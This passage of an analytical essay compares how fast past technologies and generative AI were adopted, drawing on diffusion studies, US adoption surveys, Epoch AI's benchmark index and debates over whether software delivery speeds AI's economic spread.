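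Another commenter complained, much as Yudkowsky does, that almost anything looks continuous in hindsight. He suggested asking how an invention looked to the people it affected, such as the Japanese who encountered large Western ships. Sempere denied making changes look more gradual than they were, and cited radar. Engineers improved it through many versions, but fast enough that German submarines became much less effective during the war. The radar example is a good reason to record effects as well as performance, though whether a change counts as a jump would then depend on the observer.

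The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method for copying DNA, is the strongest candidate for a shared invention on Sempere's list. He calls it revolutionary because it made possible DNA evidence in trials, HIV tests and the study of ancient DNA. Neither survey can measure this breadth. A newly created use has no earlier trend, and AI Impacts excludes any data point with fewer than two earlier ones. Sempere dates PCR but not these uses, so we can't tell from his database whether they arrived together or over many years.

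## How fast past technologies and generative AI were adopted

The jumps that AI Impacts and Sempere collected are mostly gains in what the best ship, missile or machine could do, not in how many people used them. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request, has spread unusually fast. About 62 percent of working-age Americans used it in May 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Personal computers (PCs) took 22 years to reach 70 percent.

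### Lag, share and intensity

The *adoption lag* is the time between an invention and its first use in a given country or field. The *share of adopters* is the fraction of people, homes or firms that use the technology at all, and the *intensity of use* is how much they use it, for example in hours a week. A technology can have a high share and a low intensity, as the telephone would in a country where two-thirds of people had one but each made a single call a month.

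Which places lead in adopting a technology also depends on which uses one counts. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Those in large cities were more likely to have adopted advanced uses of the internet, such as software that runs a company's internal operations, but somewhat less likely to have adopted email and web browsing. Advanced uses require expertise, which is easier to find in cities, while email is most useful to a firm far from its customers and suppliers.

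### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the lag between invention and adoption for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. The technologies came from fields including transport, telecommunications and health care, according to McCune (2008), in *Technology Adoption*. The average lag was 45 years, but it varied widely between countries and between technologies. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner.

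Part of that shortening may be an artefact of when the data end. In data that end in 2000, the longest lag that can be observed for a technology invented in 1970 is 30 years, and countries that had not adopted it by then may be missing from the average.

Economists infer both lag and intensity from the shape of each country's curve of use over time. In *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, a graph of landline calls relative to national output in six countries, from the United States to Burkina Faso, looks roughly like a single curve that someone has moved sideways and up or down. The sideways shift is the lag and the vertical shift is the intensity. If $f$ is the common curve, $D_i$ the lag of country $i$ and $b_i$ its intensity, then its use at time $t$ is

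$$y_i(t) = b_i \, f(t - D_i)$$

The two shifts are easy to confuse. If use grows by 7 percent a year everywhere, a country that started ten years late will have about half the leader's use at any date, and so will a country that started on time but uses the technology half as intensively. Researchers can tell the two shifts apart only because growth usually slows as a technology matures, so a late starter is still growing fast when the leader's curve has begun to flatten.

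In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that the lag before a technology reached poor countries converged with the lag for rich countries, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used the technologies. They estimated an average lag of 42 years from 25 technologies in 139 countries. Non-Western countries used the technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, according to a passage from their work quoted by the blog gulzar05 (2018). Comin and Mestieri attribute a significant part of the growing income gap between countries in the nineteenth century to lags, and the growing gap in the twentieth to intensity.

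*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to conflict with this. It found that within a typical technology, countries' levels of use have converged by about 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Both findings can be true if late starters catch up within each technology but the gap that eventually remains is wider for newer technologies.

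If generative AI follows this pattern, it will reach nearly every country quickly, and rich and poor countries will differ in how much their people use it. ChatGPT reportedly had over 300 million weekly users in December 2024, two years after its release, or about 4 percent of the world's population. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* summarises a May to July 2026 survey of executives in seven countries about their firms' use of AI. American firms reported the most use, and firms in Mexico and South Africa the least.

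### American users, then and now

The 45-year average can't be compared with ChatGPT's growth because it measures when a country started using a technology, which is little guide to how quickly its people took it up. The United States has better records of individual use. In October 1984, the government's monthly survey of workers first included a question about whether people used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, asked about 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 almost the same question about generative AI in August and November 2024.

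Respondents came from a commercial panel of volunteers, so Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the working-age population. When they ran the same questions through a different survey company, 40.7 percent of respondents used generative AI, compared with 39.6 percent in their own survey. Pew Research Center, which sampled people by postal address and included some without internet access, found that 27 percent of those aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues found 29 percent using it that autumn. The comparison with Pew is rough, because the surveys were months apart and "ever used" is a broader category than current use, but an excess of volunteers who like computers doesn't seem to have inflated the figures much.

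| | PCs in 1984 | Generative AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the first mass-market product | 3 | 2 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 25% | 27% |
| Adults who use it outside work | 5% | 34% |
| Adults who use it anywhere | 20% | 40% |

Nearly all of AI's lead over the PC in adoption came from use outside work. But the revised version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, puts overall use in late 2024 at 45 percent, five points higher than the earlier version, and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too. The revision equals about half a year of growth at the later pace, so small differences between technologies are weak evidence that one spread faster.

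The same economists have repeated the survey every quarter. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a table from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows that adoption rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows that use at work rose from 33.3 to 45.2 percent of employed adults over the same period. Nearly 90 percent of users say they use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Daily users would be about 15 percent of working-age adults.

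Other surveys give different figures for use at work. In February 2026, 38 percent of employed adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots at work. Gallup found 50 percent of employees using AI at work in the same month, and 13 percent using it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. Bick and colleagues' figure for that quarter was 43 percent. The figures rise as the term in the question broadens from chatbots to generative AI to AI, which probably explains some of the spread. Stanford Digital Economy Lab also notes a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which use at work has recently fallen.

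Generative AI also reached more kinds of job at once than the computer did. In late 2024, the share of workers using it was between 15 and 50 percent in every broad occupational group. In 1984, more than half of workers used computers in three groups, but fewer than a tenth did in two others. The same occupational groups tended to lead both times. Men used AI more than women did, while women used early computers more because so many secretaries used them. Motors, transistors and lasers spread less evenly across users than generative AI, though similar rates of adoption don't imply equal gains in performance.

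Even people who do nearly the same work still differ a lot in whether they use generative AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. In four out of five detailed occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used it, but the share was above 70 percent in only one in six occupations and did not reach 70 percent for any single task.

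The researchers suggest that learning to use generative AI takes a one-off effort, which people make where the benefit is clearest before applying the technology elsewhere. Workers whose jobs include tasks for which AI is popular are more likely to use it for their other tasks too, but this could also be because some people are keener on new tools. To address this, the researchers looked at influences on AI use at work that plausibly had nothing to do with a person's enthusiasm, and found that these also predicted use outside work. If they are right, use will deepen with experience.

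### Firms and a changing question

By official figures, firms have adopted AI more slowly than their workers. The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks in "producing goods or services", wording it chose to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions".

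The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* points out that when the survey question was reworded, the share of firms answering yes rose at once from about 10 percent to 17 percent, although firms had not suddenly changed what they did. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the old series had grown by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, so the new wording added about as much as a year of real growth.

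Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the Census data. Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the average over six surveys was 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 percent for every size group below 50. Use also varies by industry. In May, 39.7 percent of firms in the information industry used AI, compared with about 14 percent of retailers, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

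The series may be about to break again. Because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked businesses since 19 October 2026 whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Some owners may think the new term means something more advanced than the chatbot they use for invoices.

In November 2025, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. But the Census Bureau found that only about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of that year. TechInformed's report on Allen's note attributes the gap partly to differences in who answers, how the question is worded and how much use counts as adoption. The unit of counting alone can make a large difference. A hypothetical economy might have one company with 1,000 employees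 and nine with ten each. If only the large company adopts AI and a third of its staff use it, 10 percent of firms have adopted AI and about 31 percent of workers use it, but 92 percent of workers are at a firm that has adopted it. In the Census data, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18 percent of firms used AI around the turn of 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

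Workers also bring in tools on their own, and their managers may not know. Bick and colleagues quote the head of the software company Box, who remembers employees in the early 2010s signing up for its online storage without going through their IT departments.

Some much higher figures come from unusual samples. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners who had completed the bank's small-business training programme. Owners who seek out such training are probably quicker than most to try AI. Only 15 percent of those surveyed had fully integrated it into their core operations.

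### The claim that AI is the fastest ever

Describing his own results, Deming told The Harvard Crimson (2024) that early adoption of generative AI was "on the same scale" as that of PCs and the internet. Headlines often go further and describe AI as the fastest-spreading technology in history. PPC Land (2026), for example, reports an Edison Research survey in which 65 percent of American adults had used an AI platform in the past week, and describes AI adoption as "among the most rapid in the history of consumer media technology".

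Rankings of adoption speed depend on the start date chosen for each technology, but AI keeps its lead under any reasonable choice. Bick and colleagues date the PC to IBM's model of August 1981, the internet to April 1995, when the American government opened it to commercial traffic, and generative AI to ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, were on sale in 1977, and starting there would make the PC's adoption look even slower. The internet came closer to AI's pace, reaching 60 percent of Americans in its seventh year, while AI reached 62 percent in half that time. The two would be level only if AI's start date were moved back to about 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, when no comparable mass-market product existed.

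It is also possible to compare speeds with no start date at all. Divide the share of people who use a technology by the share who don't. If the technology spreads along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, this ratio doubles at regular intervals, and a shorter interval means faster adoption. For generative AI between August 2024 and May 2026, a period of 1.75 years, the doubling time is

$$\frac{1.75 \, \ln 2}{\ln\left(\dfrac{0.618/0.382}{0.446/0.554}\right)} \approx 1.7 \text{ years}$$

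The table does the same for the other technologies, using the share of American homes with electric wiring and the shares of Americans using PCs and the internet.

| Technology | Rise in share | Period | Doubling time of users per non-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in homes | 10% to 70% | 1910–30 | 4.6 years |
| PC | 20% to 70% | 1984–2003 | 5.9 years |
| Internet | 20% to 60% | 1997–2002 | 1.9 years |
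| Generative AI | 45% to 62% | 2024–26 | 1.7 years |

On this measure, AI has recently spread far faster than electricity or the PC but at about the same speed as the internet. An error of two percentage points in each internet figure could account for the remaining difference in speed. Most of AI's lead over the internet therefore comes from the first two years of each technology, when AI reached 45 percent of adults and the internet reached 20 percent.

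AI was easy to adopt because most people already had everything they needed to use it. PC buyers had to pay for expensive hardware, and internet users needed a modem and a subscription, whereas anyone with a phone or a computer could try ChatGPT for free. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, raise this objection to the comparison with PCs. A fairer comparison would be with other free services that ran on existing devices, such as web search or social networks. The difference in cost is a good reason not to infer from faster adoption that AI is more useful than the PC was, because people will try something free even if they expect little from it. But adoption was still fast, and the next widely useful AI system will have the same advantage.

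Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a count of users ignores how little many of them use AI. Bick and colleagues estimated hours of use from answers given in broad ranges. For example, someone who worked 40 hours, used AI on several days but not all of them, and spent between 15 minutes and an hour on it each time would have used it for half an hour to four hours, or 1.3 to 10 percent of the week. Across all workers, including the 78 percent who had not used AI that week, they estimated that 1.3 to 5.4 percent of working hours were spent using it in November 2024. The published version gives a wider range of 1 to 7 percent. Use by executives also seems light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

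The objection is probably right about AI at work in 2024, but nobody can confirm it from the same records, because the 1984 survey did not measure how much people used their computers. A secretary with a word processor may well have used it for most of the day. Early use of a technology is often shallow. American factories, for example, had electric motors for decades before most gave each machine its own.

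Hours of use are also becoming a poorer measure of how intensively people use AI. If someone spends a minute asking an AI system for a report and the system then works for an hour without help, a survey of the person's time would record one minute.

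## Large language models across many benchmarks and kinds of work

Fast adoption of generative AI doesn't prove that it improved work in many fields. The best evidence on performance comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems that researchers give to one AI system after another. Most of the systems they test are *large language models*, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Researchers can test one language model on many kinds of work in about an afternoon, far faster than anyone could have tried one electric motor on looms, cranes and printing presses.

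### One model, many tests

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. It then usually gives the model practice problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers, a method called *reinforcement learning*. After that, the model's internal settings stay fixed, and testers use the same model for every benchmark. In mathematics, a script compares the model's final answer with the correct one. In programming, the model edits faulty software, and automatic checks show whether the new version works. In computer use, the model receives screenshots and replies with clicks and keystrokes, and a script then inspects the state of the machine.

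Google launched Gemini 3 in 2025 with a table of results on nineteen benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Such tables are now routine. The one below uses figures that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November 2026. The science score is for Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards.

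| Kind of work | Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research on a computer | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Controlling a simulated robot | RoboDojo | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |

As with the transistor, the date of the invention is debatable. It could be 2017, when Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all these models, 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, or 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The date of the first product is much the same for every kind of office work, because the same chatbot drafts letters, does algebra and writes code. Any differences between fields must therefore come from the crossover dates and from whether each field's trend jumped or bent.

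### How far scores rise together

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank language models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

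People's scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly than language models' scores on different benchmarks, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). Psychologists call what these tests have in common general intelligence, or *g*. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same statistics to 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

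Correlated benchmark scores don't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. The models come from different years, and scores that all rise over time correlate even if they measure unrelated things. Epoch acknowledges this problem in its own data. One of its benchmarks is the *time horizon* measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The results run from GPT-2 in 2019 to a model from late 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Benchmarks that cover only recent models are more likely to rank them differently.

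Epoch also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination accounted for about half the variance, and its weights were all positive, so Epoch calls it general capability. Models score high on the second if they are good at operating a computer independently but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

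The share explained is only about half, though Epoch thinks most of the remainder is noise. The true share might be lower, because Epoch filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which tends to make benchmarks look more alike. Other analysts have found one, two or three underlying factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to the changing set of models and to collections of benchmarks that are too small and too similar.

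Epoch offers two explanations for the shared component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on each of them to meet customers' demand for models that do many things. Early language models fit the deep explanation, since they had learned only to predict text but beat specialised programs at many language tasks. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent one. Epoch takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

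Progress could look broad and fast in both the contingent world and the deep one. In the contingent world, it would resemble the advances that military spending produced in the 1940s, and it would slow if the money ran out. A single discovery that suddenly improved dozens of abilities, including some its developers had not worked on, is much more plausible in the deep world.

### The trend since 2023

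Epoch's Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test scores 50 percent, and a large $\alpha$ means scores rise steeply around that point. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. According to the paper, no single number can capture what a model can do, and the index uses one for simplicity.

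| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Progress clearly sped up in 2024. That year OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among the others. An earlier analysis looked for a date when the trend changed, without separating the two kinds of model, and found rates of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

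Reasoning models also brought a small step up. On Epoch's fitted trend lines, a reasoning model from September 2024 would score about 137.3 points and an ordinary model about 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump is of little use here, as it was for optical fibre, because ten years at the current rate would be 140 points and the record has risen by only 48 since GPT-4.

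Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how general the acceleration was by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data from four measures and checking which best predicted the results of the following months. Progress accelerated on the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these three measures best, though several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual problem without any tools. Its scores followed a single straight line, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in slope.

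These three findings are not independent, because the index includes some of the same mathematics tests and METR's measure. All three also concentrate on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check an answer instantly. Epoch suggests that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Claude Fable 5.2 may be the start of another acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that its score of 174 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That trend, which Epoch fitted to records up to June, gives about 168 for the model's release date, so the model was about five months ahead. Its score is at the top of the range where Epoch expected 90% of new records to fall. Epoch had just changed its statistical method, but this moved the scores of most strong models by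 only about a point.

METR has stronger evidence of a second acceleration, but only for one company. It estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from public models alone that the pace has not changed.

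It is also unclear how much a point on the index matters in practice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues that the relation between a benchmark score and anything people care about could take almost any form. An autopilot that gives the right command 99 percent of the time may be as useless as one that manages 50 percent, whereas an AI system that makes a scientific breakthrough on one attempt in a hundred could be transformative. A straight line on the index could therefore hide sudden changes in usefulness, and a bend may matter little. A smaller, technical problem is that no finite capability yields 100 percent in the index's formula, so Epoch has to treat a perfect score as slightly less than perfect. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the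 results depend on how Epoch makes this adjustment.

### High scores at different dates

A steady rise in general capability, like the steady fall in chip prices, can produce successes at different times. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.3 and difficulties of 145 and 165. If capability rises by 14 points a year, the score on each will climb from 10 to 90 percent in about a year, and the second will do so about 17 months after the first. Someone who watched only the second benchmark would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden success. The example is fairly realistic, as Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

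A model can be at a late stage of progress on one benchmark and an early stage on another. In August 2025, GPT-5 mini, on its medium setting, scored 78 percent on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

Scores on Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath, appeared to rise abruptly. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in the problems and cut the tier from 50 to 43, but the rise would still be very large after a generous allowance for those changes. Over the same 14 months, the record on the index rose by about 21 points, as much as it usually rises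 in a year and a half. Mathematics progressed somewhat faster than expected, but most of the apparent suddenness comes from the shape of the curve.

SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair real software, was long the standard test of AI programming. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A plateau in scores could therefore have meant either that models had stopped improving or that the remaining problems had faulty checks, and a rise could have come from models remembering problems from training.

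Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a desktop computer, and, using tools, 74.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. These are Anthropic's own figures, as reported in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The best result on business workflows that month was 53.9 percent. Competition mathematics was therefore well advanced more than a year before office routines, although people generally find it harder.

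A year or two is a short delay compared with the dozen years between transistor hearing aids and electronic telephone exchanges. But the dates on which models master benchmarks are weaker evidence about fields than the transistor's dates, because benchmark designers choose how hard to make their tests. Epoch suspects that a new test attracts attention mainly when the best models do badly on it. Models can master two mathematics tests further apart in time than a mathematics test and a programming test, so some of the spread reflects when each test appeared and how hard it was designed to be.

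### Robots, laboratories and office work

An obvious objection is that benchmarks sample only one kind of field. Mathematics, programming and science are separate professions for people, but a language model is given benchmark questions in all of them as text with checkable answers. On this view, the nineteen benchmarks cover far fewer than nineteen fields.

Robot control is the best test of the objection, because engineers have long built separate systems for it. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9. The ratio of points won to points missed rose almost fivefold, compared with 1.8-fold on the programming benchmark. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically for robots. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic says the improvement extends to tasks on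 which it never explicitly trained the model.

If that is right, it is evidence for the deep world and against the idea that language models improve only at text. But Anthropic's wording doesn't rule out training on other robot tasks, and a simulated arm doesn't wear out or lose a dropped part. The strongest recent result on a real factory floor came from a system made for robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Sorting parts is a narrow task, though, compared with a production worker's daily work.

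In laboratory science, much of the evidence still concerns work on paper. Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to write a report on a difficult scientific problem, such as one about viruses that infect bacteria, with the help of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Anthropic's previous model. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new. The time savings are estimates, and a comparison with teams that worked without the model would be better evidence. A good report also does not mean that anyone could carry out the experiment.

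Even on ordinary desk work, models do worse than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is inherent to benchmarks, because they need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong and so leave out messier ones.

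Results can vary as much within a single field as they do between benchmarks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involve launching one, and 25 percent of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users. All of these tasks are parts of AI research done on a computer. The objection that benchmarks cover only text and code therefore understates how uneven the models are, since their results vary widely even on that kind of work.

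Naam is right that benchmark scores overstate what models can do at work, but that point is about how capable they are and only partly about how fast they are improving. OpenAI's estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent between March and October 2026. Models' performance on real work also seems to be improving quickly, from a lower starting point.

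Language models appear to be the first enabling technology to speed up progress in several professions at nearly the same time. Growth in the index sped up in about April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon in October, and no accelerations in the records of motors, transistors or lasers are as close together. The claim holds for mathematics and programming, but the evidence for other fields is thin. The robot result comes from one release on one simulated benchmark, and the company that sells the model supplied the figures.

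Epoch suggests separating the deep and contingent explanations by building a benchmark of some unusual skill that no developer has trained for and seeing whether scores on it rise along with those on all the other benchmarks. This is hard for people outside the companies, who don't know what the training data contained and so can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

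## Whether delivery as software removes the delays of physical equipment

Electric motors worked well for decades before most factories gained much from them, partly because the old steam engines and buildings still had years of use left. Economists call a technology *embodied* if people can get it only by buying new equipment, so it spreads no faster than they replace the old. This limit mostly doesn't apply to language models. The developer installs a new version in data centres, and customers can use it the same day on a phone or computer they already own. If equipment caused most of the delay in the past, AI should affect the economy much sooner after its invention than the motor did.

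### Reasons to expect a faster spread

AI is also easy to fit into existing work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, contrasts two ways for it to enter a hospital. A hospital that wants a program to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the program to its systems and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can ask ChatGPT without getting permission. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that sceptics look only at the most cautious.

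The 76 percent may be too high. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes, but only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The two surveys can't be measuring the same habit, and the difference probably comes from who answered and what counted as a clinical decision.

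The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compares AI with new employees. Companies hire all the time, though hiring is slow and employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones. An AI system as able as a person would be easier to take on, because it could read all the company's files in minutes and the company could copy a system that had already proved itself. Patel concludes that slow uptake is a sign that AI lacks abilities people have. He describes a biologist who had to judge whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. A person just learns such a task, and a researcher could train a model to do it, but nobody would build a training programme for every small task in every laboratory.

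If Patel is right, AI could spread very quickly once it learns on the job as people do. But an AI system that takes over one person's job in an unchanged company may save a salary without bringing the larger gains that come from redesigning the work. Similarly, a motor did little for a factory when it only replaced the steam engine. Optimists reply that AI, unlike a motor, might do some of the redesigning itself.

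### What instant delivery leaves undone

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which makes a technology available, from diffusion, in which people and organisations learn to use it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They think instant delivery has made diffusion only "slightly faster". Nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

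Delivery as software may also make AI seem to be spreading faster than it is. In the 1990s, people usually tried the internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for prices to fall, so they had some practice by the time they paid for a connection. Now each new AI ability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, and they usually decide not to.

Reasoning models are a weaker example of slow adoption than they seem. They had been available for a year, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that the use of reasoning rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose for itself when to reason at length. Users had learned nothing new, so a developer can sometimes deliver the missing redesign overnight, as well as the model. This works for problems inside the product, but a software update can't change the liability rules a hospital works under.

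Errors are the main obstacle in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all make hospitals check such tools before relying on them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of testing.

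The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that self-driving cars took so long because AI learned poorly from data, which could improve. That is a fair point about learning, but a company also has to show that its car is safe. If human drivers have a certain kind of serious accident once in 10 million miles, a company needs about 30 million miles without one to be 95 percent confident that its car does better, however quickly the car learned to drive. Simulations could reduce the number of miles, though only if regulators trusted them.

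Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in February 2026 that AI would spread "much faster than any previous technology" but not instantly (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). A developer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but large companies adopt it many months after start-ups do. Their lawyers have to approve it, their security staff have to check it, and their executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and plan how 3,000 developers will get access. Amodei would like to sell to these companies sooner, so his account of their delays is credible.

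Physical work adds more delays, and the two sides partly agree on this. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry, where companies may have to build robots and refit factories, but it thinks companies can overcome these barriers. Amodei notes that even if AI invented a cure for a disease, someone would still have to manufacture the drug and get it approved. The Covid-19 vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone.

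### Software as a test case

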